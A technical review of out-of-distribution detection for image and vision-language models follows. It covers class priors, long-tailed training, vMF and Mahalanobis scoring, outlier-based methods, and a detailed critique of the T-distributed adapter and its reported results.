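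SUPREME and this fine-tuning method score almost equally well on the usual four datasets, but their near-OOD results are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 71.4% for SUPREME on OpenOOD's near-OOD images. Their FPR95 for plain MCM on the far-OOD images is 69.9%, while Kim and Hwang's is 44.1%, so the two tests must be set up differently.

### Stated distributions and stored neighbours compared

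Several of these experiments scored the same features in both ways, with a Mahalanobis distance and with the distance to a stored neighbour. The FPR95 figures are averages over each study's OOD collections:

| ID data | Training | Mahalanobis | Stored neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary classification | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Supervised contrastive | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary classification | 87.4% | 54.7% |
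| ImageNet | Supervised contrastive | 63.2% | 38.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Supervised contrastive | 67.2% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIDER | 44.4% | 46.9% |

The nearest-neighbour distance did better in every row except the last, where training had made the classes compact and well separated. Modelling an explicit distribution seems to help when the features roughly follow that distribution. Feature length may also explain part of the ImageNet gap, since Müller and Hein later found that it harms the Mahalanobis score on many networks. The neighbour distance is not always better on features that haven't been trained to form compact classes. In Ahnouch and Elaachak's test of CLIP without further training, a single Gaussian detected images from other datasets much better than the neighbour distance did.

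The costs differ by a factor of about a thousand. These are the sizes for 1,000 classes and 512-dimensional CLIP features, at four bytes per number:

| What the detector stores | Size |
| --- | --- |
| One centre per class | 2 MB |
| One centre per class and a shared covariance | 2.6 MB |
| 16 features per class | 33 MB |
| All 1.28 million ImageNet features | 2.6 GB |

A vMF distribution with a shared $\kappa$ needs only a centre for each class, so it can work with few photographs. It fits poorly when a class forms several clusters. Suppose the camera's daylight photographs of foxes lie at −40° on a circle and its infrared ones at 40°. The average direction is 0°, so every fox photograph has a cosine of about 0.77 with the fox centre. A photograph of an unlisted animal at 0° has a cosine of 1, so it gets a higher fox score than any photograph of a real fox. The user could fit two centres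 to the class, but would have to know that there are two clusters and have enough infrared photographs to locate the second centre.

Stored neighbours handle this case without any such decision, as long as both clusters contain enough stored foxes. The unlisted animal is 0.68 away from the nearest fox, while a new fox lies close to many stored ones. But suppose the detector has stored hundreds of daylight foxes and only five infrared ones, and uses $k = 10$. The tenth neighbour of a new infrared fox is a daylight fox 1.29 away, so the detector scores the real fox as less familiar than the unlisted animal. Lowering $k$ to 5 corrects this but makes the score noisier everywhere else.

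## Why rare classes are mistaken for unknown ones

A detector that has stored only five infrared images of foxes may reject the next one as unknown. The same thing happens to whole classes when the data are long-tailed, with many images for a few head classes and few images for each of the many tail classes. The causes are how the density combines the classes, how training arranges the features, and how little can be learned about a class from a few images.

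### Class priors in the density

When a detector models each class separately, the density of a feature $z$ over all the accepted classes is

$$p(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, p(z \mid c)$$

where the prior $\pi_c$ is the share of ID images that belong to class $c$. Close to one class and far from the others, a single term makes up almost the whole sum, so $\log p(z) \approx \log \pi_c + \log p(z \mid c)$.

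Suppose deer make up 10% of the accepted animals at the forest camera and wildcats 0.1%, and the two class densities have the same shape. A typical deer and a typical wildcat then have the same value of $\log p(z \mid c)$, but the wildcat's total is lower by $\ln(0.1/0.001) = \ln 100$, or about 4.6. Raising the threshold therefore rejects the typical wildcat before the typical deer.

How much a difference of 4.6 matters depends on how much the log density varies within a class. For Gaussian features in 512 dimensions, the log density has a standard deviation of 16, so a threshold that rejects 5% of deer rejects about 8.5% of wildcats. If the detector instead uses a vMF distribution with $\kappa = 100$, the value that matches CLIP's temperature, and the cosines with the class centre have a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard deviation of the log density is only 3. A threshold that rejects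 5% of deer then rejects about 46% of wildcats.

Keeping the priors can make sense for a user who wants the fewest errors in total. If the camera records 100 deer for every wildcat, an ambiguous photograph near the wildcat centre is less likely to show a wildcat than it would be if wildcats were common. The priors do harm when the rare species are the reason for having the camera, or when the proportions of species in use differ from those in training.

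Several detectors already omit the class priors, including MCM, the Mahalanobis score and the equally weighted vMF mixture. Detectors that use distances to stored neighbours include them implicitly, because a class with a hundredth as many images as another also has a hundredth as many stored points. If the features vary in about 20 directions, the distance to the $k$-th neighbour is then about 26% larger for the rarer class, since $100^{1/20} \approx 1.26$.

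Giving every class the same weight raises the wildcats' scores by 4.6 relative to the deer's. It raises the score of a lynx whose feature lies near the wildcat centre by the same amount, so it doesn't help separate the lynx from the wildcats. To keep rejecting as many lynxes as before, the user has to raise the threshold and so wrongly reject some deer.

In experiments, corrections of this kind have helped classification more than detection. *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added three standard corrections for class imbalance, one at a time, to outlier exposure. Outlier exposure trains a classifier on extra images from outside the listed classes and teaches it to spread its probability evenly over the listed classes when it sees them. One of the corrections, logit adjustment, builds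 the priors into the classifier's outputs. It raised accuracy on CIFAR100-LT from 39.3% to 42.1% but left AUROC at 0.726. None of the three improved AUROC by more than 0.001 on either of the two datasets.

CIFAR10-LT and CIFAR100-LT are thinned-out versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The largest class is usually 100 times the size of the smallest (an imbalance ratio of 100), which gives class sizes from 5,000 images down to 50 in CIFAR10-LT and from 500 to 5 in CIFAR100-LT. The test sets still have equal numbers of images per class, so these benchmarks favour detectors that ignore the training proportions.

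### How training squeezes the tail

Removing the priors from the score cannot undo what they did to the features during training. In an ordinary softmax classifier, each class $t$ has a weight vector $w_t$, and an image with feature $z$ and label $y$ changes it in proportion to

$$\Delta w_t \propto \big(\mathbb{1}[y = t] - p_t(z)\big)\, z$$

where $p_t(z)$ is the probability the classifier currently gives to class $t$, and $\mathbb{1}[y=t]$ is 1 for images of that class and 0 for all others. Images of the class pull $w_t$ towards themselves, and all other images push it away.

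In CIFAR10-LT, 50 images pull the smallest class's weight vector towards their features, while more than 12,000 images from other classes push it away. The thousands of head images push the weight vectors of any two tail classes in nearly the same direction. Only the few images in each tail class move them in different directions, so the vectors tend to end up close together. The classifier also learns that head labels are usually right, which moves the boundary between a head class and a tail class towards the tail class. An unfamiliar image that falls between the two will probably get the head label.

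In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) counted the errors of three detectors on CIFAR10-LT. The ID images that the detectors rejected came mostly from tail classes, while the OOD images that they accepted were mostly classified as head classes. Wang and colleagues plotted the features and found that tail classes such as "horse" and "ship" overlapped heavily with OOD images, while the head classes "airplane" and "automobile" stayed apart from them. When the model was trained on the balanced CIFAR-10 instead, the OOD images were well separated from every class.

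Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, measured the difference by testing tail and head images against OOD images separately. These are the AUROCs for outlier exposure and for their own method, COCL:

| ID data | Method | Tail against OOD | Head against OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR10-LT | Outlier exposure | 0.826 | 0.960 |
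| CIFAR10-LT | COCL | 0.919 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR100-LT | Outlier exposure | 0.641 | 0.844 |
| CIFAR100-LT | COCL | 0.749 | 0.877 |

Wang and colleagues also compared training on CIFAR-10 with training on CIFAR10-LT. With CIFAR10-LT, AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.723 for the highest class probability and from 0.967 to 0.899 for outlier exposure. Some of that drop may come from the smaller training set rather than the imbalance, because CIFAR10-LT has about 12,400 images, a quarter as many as CIFAR-10.

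Training can also make a feature's length depend on the size of its class. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, found that tail features were between 1.13 and 1.49 times as long as head features in several trained networks. *MARVEL* (2026), which develops a vMF classifier for long-tailed data, instead describes head features as longer. Scaling every feature to length one removes the difference in either case.

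### Fitting a class to a few images

Even with perfect features, a tail class is hard to model. Suppose its features are Gaussian in $d$ dimensions and the covariance $\Sigma$ is known exactly. The mean estimated from $n$ images still has a random error with covariance $\Sigma/n$. The difference between a new image's features and the estimated mean therefore has covariance $(1+1/n)\Sigma$, so the squared Mahalanobis distance averages $d(1+1/n)$ instead of $d$. This lowers the log density by $d/(2n)$ on average.

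The following table shows the effect for 512 dimensions, with a threshold that would accept 95% of new images if the mean were known exactly:

| Images of the class | Average loss in log density | New images accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 51 | 10% |
| 10 | 26 | 54% |
| 50 | 5 | 91% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 95% |

With five images, the loss is 11 times the 4.6 from the priors. Real detectors should lose less than this because shrinkage reduces the weight of many of the 512 directions, but the loss will still be greatest for the smallest classes.

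The user can correct for this by multiplying each class's squared distance by $n/(n+1)$, which restores 95% acceptance for every class. However, the five-image class then accepts squared distances up to 679 instead of 566, so more lynxes pass as wildcats. When the spread is also unknown, the appropriate distribution for a new image is Student's t, whose heavier tails also motivate the T-distributed adapter.

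With few images, estimates of spread have the opposite error and come out too small. The vMF concentration $\kappa$ is estimated from the length of the average feature, which is longer when there are few images because their random differences cancel less completely. For a class whose images have an average cosine of 0.8 with the true centre, five images give an average feature about 0.84 long. The estimate of $\kappa$ is then about 1,500 instead of 1,100, and with one image it is infinite. The class therefore looks tighter than it is, and the detector rejects more of its images.

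A separate covariance for each class is out of the question for the tail, because five images vary in at most four directions. Peng, Chen and Gu test a simple repair that they call hyperspherical pooled Mahalanobis (HPM). It is essentially *Mahalanobis++*, with unit-length features and a shared covariance, plus a small constant added to every variance. They first trained a network with ordinary cross-entropy and a correction for the priors, without any outlier images. On its features, the AUROCs were:

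| Feature length | Covariance | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | One per class | 0.465 | 0.504 |
| Original | Shared | 0.454 | 0.548 |
| One | One per class | 0.777 | 0.720 |
| One | Shared | 0.857 | 0.784 |

Most of the improvement comes from the scaling. The shared covariance helps much more once the lengths are equal. Most of the images used to estimate that covariance come from head classes, so it describes tail classes well only if they vary in the same ways as head classes.

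The repair was much weaker in a near-OOD test on 100 ImageNet classes, where it raised the score with the same plain training from 0.529 to only 0.635. With features from the method of Wang and colleagues, the repair reached 0.883, so the training mattered a great deal in this test.

### Training with outlier images

That method, PASCL, adds a contrastive loss to outlier exposure. The loss pulls tail images of the same class together and pushes them away from other tail classes and from the outlier images. It leaves out head images because they are so numerous that the network would mostly learn to separate them, which it can already do. It also doesn't pull the outlier images together, since they show many unrelated things. A second training stage then adjusts a separate output branch for classification.

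Detection improved only slightly on CIFAR100-LT, with AUROC rising from 0.729 to 0.733. Accuracy rose from 39.0% to 43.1%, mostly because of the separate branch. Miao and colleagues suggest that a tail class has too few images for this kind of push and pull to work well.

*EAT* (Wei, Wang and Zhang, 2023) adds abstention classes to the classifier for outlier images, three for CIFAR10-LT and 30 for CIFAR100-LT. The outlier images have no labels for these classes, so at each training step the network assigns each image to the abstention class it currently gives the highest probability, then trains on that label. The OOD score of a new image is the total probability of the abstention classes.

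EAT also cuts patches from tail images and pastes them onto outlier or head-class images. If all ten photographs of a wildcat come from one clearing, a network may learn to recognise the clearing instead of the animal. Pasting the wildcat onto other backgrounds makes that harder. A patch may not include the animal, so these composite images have a weight of only 0.05 in training.

The abstention classes seem to contribute more to detection than the pasted images do. With CIFAR100-LT as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD images, AUROC fell from 0.831 to 0.740 without the abstention classes and to 0.795 without the pasted images.

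COCL uses a single outlier class but gives each tail class a learned prototype, a vector that represents the class in every training step, however few of its images appear. One loss pulls tail images toward their class's prototype and away from outlier images. Another pulls outlier images together and pushes them away from head images, so that fewer unfamiliar images are mistaken for head classes.

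The table gives average AUROCs. The CIFAR results come from ResNet-18 and the ImageNet-LT results from ResNet-50. VMF-GOS, a newer method, needs no outlier images.

| Method | Outlier images | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 0.898 | 0.729 | 0.663 |
| PASCL | Yes | 0.910 | 0.733 | 0.680 |
| EAT | Yes | 0.929 | 0.755 | 0.698 |
| COCL | Yes | 0.933 | 0.783 | 0.719 |
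| VMF-GOS | No | 0.917 | 0.771 | Not reported |

The FPR95 figures for these methods are not all comparable. The papers on PASCL, EAT and VMF-GOS swap ID and OOD in the usual definition, reporting the share of ID images flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. PASCL's FPR95 on CIFAR10-LT is 33.4% by that definition but 42.9% by the usual one, which Miao and colleagues use. AUROC is the same under both definitions.

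Peng, Chen and Gu question whether such elaborate training is necessary. When they retrained these methods without outlier images and scored the features with HPM, PASCL reached an AUROC of 0.793 on CIFAR100-LT, COCL 0.769 and EAT 0.701. Their own plain training reached 0.784. The comparison puts EAT and COCL at a disadvantage, because it removes the images they were designed to learn from and doesn't use their outlier classes for scoring. But it shows that a poor scoring method can make simple training look worse than it is.

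### Correcting the score for imbalance

COCL also adjusts its outputs for the priors, and here the adjustment clearly improves detection. If $f_i$ is the classifier's output for class $i$ and $n_i$ is the class's share of the training images, the corrected probabilities are

$$P(y=i \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x) - \tau\log n_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x) - \tau\log n_j}}$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. The sum includes the outlier class, which gets $n = 1$, so its output doesn't change. A class with a share of 0.001 gains $6.9\tau$ and one with a share of 0.1 gains $2.3\tau$. The difference is $4.6\tau$, the same $\ln 100$ as before.

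Adding only this correction to a classifier with an outlier class raised AUROC on CIFAR10-LT from 0.899 to 0.921 and tail-class accuracy from 56.5% to 76.6%. It probably works better than the logit adjustment that Wang and colleagues tried because it changes the balance between each listed class and the outlier class. Without an outlier class, the adjustment only changes the balance among the listed classes.

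ImOOD, the method of Liu and colleagues, derives a correction for any detector that estimates the probability that an image is ID. Write $P(\text{ID}\mid x)$ for the estimate learned from imbalanced data and $P^{\text{bal}}(\text{ID}\mid x)$ for the one that balanced data would have given. Then

$$P^{\text{bal}}(\text{ID}\mid x) = \beta(x)\,P(\text{ID}\mid x), \qquad \beta(x) = \sum_y \gamma_y(x)\,\frac{P(y \mid x, \text{ID})}{P(y)}$$

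where $P(y)$ is the prior of class $y$ and $\gamma_y(x)$ allows for differences between the balanced and imbalanced data in how likely the image is.

In CIFAR10-LT, the largest class has a prior of about 0.4 and the smallest about 0.004. If $\gamma$ is one divided by the number of classes, $\beta$ is about 0.25 for an image that the classifier confidently assigns to the largest class and about 25 for one it confidently assigns to the smallest. An ID probability of 0.8 for an image assigned to the largest class falls to 0.2, while an ID probability of 0.02 for an image assigned to the smallest rises to 0.5.

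A constant $\gamma$ cannot be right in general, since it would raise a tail image's ID probability from 0.5 to 12.5. ImOOD therefore learns $\gamma$ from the data and penalises corrected values above one. It applies the correction during training, so the finished detector needs no extra step. Liu and colleagues report consistent improvements on CIFAR10-LT, CIFAR100-LT and ImageNet-LT. The correction relies on OOD images getting head labels, as they usually do. If the classifier labelled an unlisted lynx as a wildcat, the lynx would get the same boost as a real wildcat.

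### Making outliers from a vMF distribution

Users may lack suitable outlier images or be unable to use them for privacy reasons. *VMF-GOS* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generates artificial outlier features from the ID data instead. It fits a vMF distribution to each class and places the outliers in a ring around the class, just outside most of its images.

To find the ring, they use an approximation. If $t$ is the cosine between an image's feature and its class centre, then for large $\kappa$

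$$\xi = 2\kappa(1-t) \sim \chi^2_{d-1}$$

so $\xi$ has a known mean of $d-1$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(d-1)}$. The method draws $\xi$ from between two and three standard deviations above the mean, converts it back to a cosine with $t = 1 - \xi/2\kappa$, and builds the outlier as

$$z_{\text{out}} = t\mu + \sqrt{1-t^2}\; v$$

where $v$ is a random unit vector at right angles to the class centre $\mu$. In 512 dimensions $\xi$ lies between 575 and 607, and with $\kappa = 1{,}100$ the outliers have cosines of 0.72 to 0.74 with the centre. Every class gets the same number of outliers, whatever its size.

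Training then uses these outliers as extra negatives in a contrastive loss. Training also uses logit adjustment and a loss that separates the energy scores of real and artificial features. At test time, the detector adjusts each image slightly before scoring it, as ODIN does.

The approximation fails when $\kappa$ is small for the number of dimensions. With $\kappa = 100$ in 512 dimensions, the formula gives cosines below $-1.8$, which are impossible. Tail classes have another problem if their $\kappa$ is estimated from very few images. With the estimate of 1,500 from five images, the ring moves in to cosines of 0.80 to 0.81 with the estimated centre, while new images of the class would average only about 0.76, so the artificial outliers would be closer to the centre than real images are on average. However, Peng, Yu and colleagues report better detection for small classes than DARL, an earlier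 method that makes outliers by mixing training images, so the problem may be mild in practice.

On CIFAR10-LT, VMF-GOS had a lower AUROC than EAT. On CIFAR100-LT it was ahead on average, but mainly because of one OOD collection:

| OOD images, with CIFAR100-LT as ID data | EAT | VMF-GOS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.831 | 0.984 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.811 | 0.895 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.683 | 0.717 |
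| CIFAR-10 | 0.616 | 0.637 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.783 | 0.679 |
| Textures | 0.803 | 0.711 |

Without the house numbers, EAT's average is 0.739 and that of VMF-GOS is 0.728.

The result also depends heavily on the ODIN step. With a plain energy score, VMF-GOS had an AUROC of 0.703 on CIFAR100-LT, slightly below the 0.715 of a network without any of its additions. ODIN raised this to 0.771 but did not improve the other network. The ablation also supports the earlier finding about priors. Logit adjustment alone lowered AUROC from 0.715 to 0.694, but it helped when combined with the artificial outliers.

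### Whether class names help the tail

PASCL, EAT, COCL and VMF-GOS all train image classifiers that have no text encoder, so their results don't transfer directly to a CLIP-like model. Leaving CLIP's encoders unchanged avoids the squeezing that comes from training on the user's own long-tailed data, but fine-tuning them can bring it back. The priors and the small samples matter whenever the user fits distributions to the features of photographs, whichever encoder produces them.

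CLIP also has a text feature for every class name, which the other networks lack. In their 2025 survey of CLIP-like detectors, Li, Zhang and colleagues propose using text descriptions to help tail classes. This should work best for animals that are rare in the camera's images but common on the web. For example, CLIP was probably trained on thousands of captioned images of wildcats but few of an obscure beetle.

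The vMF distribution gives a natural way to combine the two sources. If the text suggests a centre $m$, and $\kappa_0$ expresses how far the user trusts it, the best estimate of the class centre after $n$ photographs points in the direction of

$$\kappa_0\, m + \kappa \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i$$

With $\kappa_0 = 5\kappa$, the text counts for roughly as much as five photographs, so it would strongly affect a class with five photographs and hardly affect one with 500.

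Because of the modality gap, adding a raw text feature to the estimate of a rare class's centre would make the estimate worse. If a class's photographs have an average cosine of 0.8 with its true centre, the centre computed from five of them already has a cosine of about 0.95 with the true centre. A matching text and photograph have a cosine of only about 0.3, so the raw text feature would have a cosine below 0.4 with the true centre. The user first has to map text features into the image region. A map learned from the head classes, which have plenty of photographs, might then give usable centres for the tail classes.

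SUPREME avoids the gap by scoring text and image centres separately, but its tests used 16 photographs for every class, so they don't show what happens when one class has 500 and another has five. A direct test would cut some classes in a balanced dataset to 50 photographs and then to five, and compare text centres, image centres and both together on images from those classes.

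## The T-distributed adapter and its results

Yang, Lu and Yu (2025), in *Adapting Multi-Modal Large Language Model to Concept Drift from Pre-Training Onwards*, train a vision-language model on long-tailed images and captions, whereas the methods for long-tailed data described so far train image classifiers. They replace the usual exponential similarity between features with a function based on Student's t-distribution, and call the component that uses it the T-distributed adapter. They argue that the adapter protects tail classes during training and makes OOD images easier to detect.

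### Imbalance and novelty as concept drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the statistics of a stream of data. If $X$ is an input and $y$ its label, drift occurs between times $t$ and $t+1$ when

$$P_t(X, y) \ne P_{t+1}(X, y)$$

Yang and colleagues extend this definition to several streams at once, one for images and one for texts. They treat class imbalance as gradual drift, in which $P(X)$ changes but $P(y \mid X)$ does not, and OOD images as sudden drift, in which both change.

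The definition of gradual drift doesn't fit class imbalance well. Suppose the training data contain 100 deer for every wildcat, the test data contain equal numbers, and one blurred photograph fits both species equally well. The probability that it shows a wildcat is about 1% under the training proportions and 50% under the test proportions. So this probability changes, although each species looks the same in both datasets. $P(y \mid X)$ stays the same only for images that could belong to just one class.

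The reported results also do not measure how soon the model detects a change in the data or recovers from it. The design includes a sliding window over recent data, which detects changes and triggers model updates, but the experiments compare fixed training sets with fixed test sets. Detecting drift in a stream is a different task from flagging a single image. One lynx among 10,000 photographs hardly alters the stream's distribution, but an OOD detector should still flag it.

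### From captions to a detector

The model follows the design of BLIP, an earlier vision-language model. It has an image encoder, a text encoder and a decoder that writes captions from image features. The text encoder is BERT, which is tiny by current standards, even though the paper's title includes the phrase "large language model".

Pre-training matches images with their captions as CLIP does, but measures similarity with the T-distributed function. A slowly updated copy of the encoders supplies soft targets, so a caption that also fits another image in the batch doesn't count as completely wrong for that image. The decoder learns to write the captions word by word, and its loss also helps train the encoders.

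For classification, Yang and colleagues freeze the image encoder and the decoder. They train a small classifier on top, which combines image and text features and places the result on the unit sphere. This stage also contains a mixture of experts, a set of small networks with a router that uses the T-distributed function to send each feature to suitable ones.

Detection needs no further training and no outlier images. The detector scores an image by its $k$-th nearest stored feature, using the T-distributed function instead of the usual distance.

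### A density without a concentration

The starting point is a density on the unit sphere. For a feature $z$ and a class centre $\mu$, both of length one,

$$p(z) \propto \frac{2}{\kappa\,(1-\mu^{\top}z)}$$

Yang and colleagues call $\kappa$ the concentration, as in the vMF distribution. But here $\kappa$ only multiplies the whole expression by a constant, and normalisation removes any such constant. The actual density is

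$$p(z) = \frac{C_d}{1-\mu^{\top}z}$$

where $C_d$ depends only on the number of dimensions $d$. Every value of $\kappa$ therefore gives the same distribution. (The normalising constant printed in the paper is also wrong, by a factor of about 40 in 512 dimensions, but neither training nor detection uses it.)

This distribution is almost uniform. Its average cosine with the centre is $1/(d-2)$, which is 0.002 in 512 dimensions, so a typical feature lies 89.9° from the centre of its own class. The T-distributed density has no parameter to adjust for a tighter class, whereas a vMF distribution can use a larger $\kappa$, such as the 1,100 needed for an average cosine of 0.8.

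Training uses a slightly different function:

$$L_T(\mu, z) = \frac{2}{\kappa\,(1-\mu^{\top}z) + \varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = 1$$

The term $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when a feature coincides with the centre. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $\kappa$ leaves $1-\mu^{\top}z + \varepsilon/\kappa$ in the denominator, so $\kappa$ affects the function's shape only through the ratio $\varepsilon/\kappa$. The function falls to half its peak where $1-\mu^{\top}z$ equals that ratio. With $\kappa = 16$, the setting that worked best, the half-peak is at a cosine of about 0.94, or 20° from the centre.

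The function is better understood as a similarity score that is high near a centre and falls with distance than as a probability distribution. Even with $\varepsilon$ included, it would make an almost uniform distribution in 512 dimensions. The method also does not fit it to the observed spread of a class, as one would fit a Gaussian or a vMF distribution.

### Whether the tail is light

Yang and colleagues describe their function as light-tailed, meaning that it falls away from the centre faster than the vMF function $e^{\kappa\mu^{\top}z}$. Their evidence is a plot that shows the T-distributed function with $\kappa$ at 16, 64 and 128 beside the vMF function with $\kappa = 1$. The comparison depends on those choices. These are the values at a cosine of 0.5, as a share of each function's peak:

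| Function | $\kappa$ | Share of peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T-distributed | 16 | 0.11 |
| T-distributed | 64 | 0.03 |
| T-distributed | 128 | 0.015 |
| vMF | 1 | 0.61 |
| vMF | 16 | 0.0003 |

For the same $\kappa$, the T-distributed function has a heavier tail than the vMF function. Relative to its peak, the T-distributed function is $1/(1+u)$ and the vMF function is $e^{-u}$, where $u = \kappa(1-\mu^{\top}z)$. Since $e^u \geq 1+u$, the first is at least as large as the second at every cosine. Using the same $\kappa$ is a fair comparison because both functions begin to fall at the same rate as a feature moves away from the centre.

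The origin of the function also suggests a heavy tail. Yang and colleagues took the idea from t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat page. For unit vectors, $1-\mu^{\top}z$ is half the squared distance between them, so

$$L_T(\mu, z) = \frac{2}{1 + \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\lVert z-\mu\rVert^2}$$

which is the function that t-SNE uses on the page, apart from scale. It comes from Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, and t-SNE uses it because its heavy tail leaves room for moderately different points to move apart.

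A heavy tail would suit an argument from an earlier version of the paper. Yang, Lu and Yu (2024), in *Adapting Multi-modal Large Language Model to Concept Drift*, object to the vMF function because it is "winner-take-all", meaning that a class with a slightly higher cosine than its rivals gets a disproportionate share of the probability. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.6 with deer and 0.5 with wildcat, and $\kappa$ is 16. If each class's probability is its share of the total similarity, the vMF function gives deer 83%, while the T-distributed function gives deer 55% because it falls more slowly as the cosine decreases.

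### How hard a head image pushes

Yang and colleagues also argue from gradients. The derivative of the similarity determines how strongly a head-class image pushes the centre of a tail class. They state that once $\kappa \ge 1$, this derivative is smaller for the T-distributed function than for the vMF function. With $s$ for the cosine between a head image and a tail centre, the two derivatives have sizes

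$$\frac{2\kappa}{(\kappa(1-s)+1)^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \kappa\, e^{\kappa s}$$

The claim is true at $\kappa = 1$ but fails at $\kappa = 16$ for cosines below about −0.35. For example, at a cosine of −0.5 the T-distributed derivative is 0.051 and the vMF derivative is 0.005.

Few features lie that far from a centre, so these exceptions alone would barely weaken the argument. The difference in scale is a more serious problem. At $\kappa = 16$ the vMF function peaks at $e^{16}$, or about 8.9 million, while the T-distributed function peaks at 2, so the vMF derivative is larger over most of the range. But a contrastive loss normally divides each similarity by the total, which cancels any common factor. If each derivative is divided by its function's peak, the T-distributed one is larger at every cosine below 0.84.

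The effect on a tail class is easier to see in the loss. Suppose a photograph of a deer has a cosine of 0.8 with the deer centre and 0.3 with the wildcat centre, and the loss is the negative logarithm of deer's share of the total similarity. With the vMF function at $\kappa = 16$, wildcat's share is only 0.03%, so the photograph is already well classified and the loss changes by just 0.005 per unit of change in the wildcat cosine. With the T-distributed function, wildcat's share is 26% and the loss changes by 0.34 per unit, more than 60 times as much.

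Yang and colleagues do not write out their contrastive loss, so the exact ratio may differ. If the loss instead applies a softmax to the T-distributed similarities, the rate is 0.09, still far above the vMF figure. Either way, a head image pushes harder on the tail centre than with the vMF function.

So if the adapter protects tail classes, it is more likely because training with it keeps separating classes after an exponential similarity would have nearly stopped. A well-classified image still produces a noticeable loss, and the easiest way to reduce it further is to move the other centres away. The protection probably doesn't come from shielding tail-class centres from head images.

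### Why the score is plain cosine

At test time, the T-distributed function cannot change which images the detector flags. Its derivative is always positive, so it increases with the cosine. The $k$-th most similar stored feature is therefore the same whether similarity is measured by the cosine or the T-distributed function, and the images keep the same order.

For example, with $\kappa = 16$ a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.77 and a cosine of 0.8 becomes 0.48. Accepting images above 0.48 on the new scale gives the same decisions as accepting those above a cosine of 0.8. AUROC and FPR95 do not change either. On the same features, a nearest-neighbour detector with plain cosine would give identical results, although Yang and colleagues attribute their detection to the distribution on the sphere. Any improvement has to come from how the adapter changes the features during training.

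The choice of function would matter if the detector added up similarities across classes. Suppose one image has cosines of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 with three class centres, while another has 0.75 with all three. With $\kappa = 16$ and each function divided by its peak, the vMF sums are 0.20 and 0.05, so the first image looks more familiar. The T-distributed sums are 0.51 and 0.60, so the second does. Objects outside the listed classes often fall between classes, as the second image does, so this reversal would tend to make detection worse.

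### What training does to the angles

The evidence for better features comes from angles measured after pre-training on ImageNet and on ImageNet-LT, its long-tailed version. For each class, Yang and colleagues averaged the image features and the text features of the test set to get an image centre and a text centre. They also computed 100 centres from OOD images and texts. The table gives average angles:

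| Training data and similarity | Image and text centres of the same class | Centres of different classes | ID and OOD centres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, cosine | 33.0° | 84.3° | 98.4° |
| ImageNet-LT, cosine | 49.2° | 76.5° | 80.7° |
| ImageNet-LT, T-distributed | 36.2° | 85.6° | 101.3° |

With the usual cosine loss, long-tailed data moved matching images and texts farther apart and different classes closer together. On average, the OOD centres were only 4.2° farther from an ID class than the other ID classes were. The T-distributed function widened that margin to 15.7°, slightly more than the 14.1° margin with the cosine loss on balanced data.

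These large changes fit the idea that the function keeps separating classes for longer. But the table has no row for balanced data with the T-distributed function, so we can't tell from it whether the function corrects an effect of imbalance or spreads features out regardless of the data. Ordinary contrastive training also spreads features differently at different temperatures, and the comparison uses only one setting, so ordinary training at another temperature might have done as well.

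We can learn little about near-OOD images from an average angle. With 1,000 classes, a lynx could lie 30° from the wildcat centre and about 101.4° from each of the others. A detector would almost certainly accept it as a wildcat, even though its average angle would be 101.3°.

### The detection results

The main detection test used CIFAR100-LT, with an imbalance ratio of 100, as ID data and a ResNet-34 as the image encoder. The table compares the adapter's FPR95 with those of two nearest-neighbour methods. CIDER has two rows because Yang and colleagues report different figures for it from those in the original paper by Ming and colleagues.

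| Method | Training data | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Texture | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised contrastive | CIFAR-100 | 39.2% | 49.0% | 75.0% | 57.2% | 55.1% |
| CIDER, original figures | CIFAR-100 | 23.1% | 16.2% | 71.7% | 43.9% | 38.7% |
| CIDER, as given by Yang and colleagues | Not stated | 12.6% | 30.2% | 46.0% | 35.6% | 31.1% |
| T-distributed adapter | CIFAR100-LT | 8.3% | 20.3% | 32.5% | 45.1% | 26.6% |

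The adapter has the lowest average FPR95. Compared with the original CIDER figures, its FPR95 is clearly lower on SVHN and iSUN but slightly higher on LSUN and Texture. Its AUROCs are higher than both sets of CIDER figures on all four collections, at 0.987 on SVHN, 0.975 on LSUN, 0.952 on iSUN and 0.963 on Texture.

The methods did not train on the same data. Yang and colleagues include five baselines besides CIDER, and all 40 figures for those five match, after rounding, the results that Ming and colleagues published for ordinary CIFAR-100. Those baselines therefore almost certainly trained on 500 images per class. CIFAR100-LT has roughly a fifth as many images in total and as few as five in a class.

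This difference favours the baselines, so the adapter's result is more impressive if everything else was equal. But the comparison leaves open the main question of whether the adapter handles imbalance better than other methods, as it is supposed to, because none of these five baselines had to handle imbalance.

The source of the revised CIDER figures is unclear. They don't match Ming and colleagues' main results or their averages over three runs. If they come from a new run on CIFAR100-LT, CIDER did better on average with a fifth of the data, which would be surprising.

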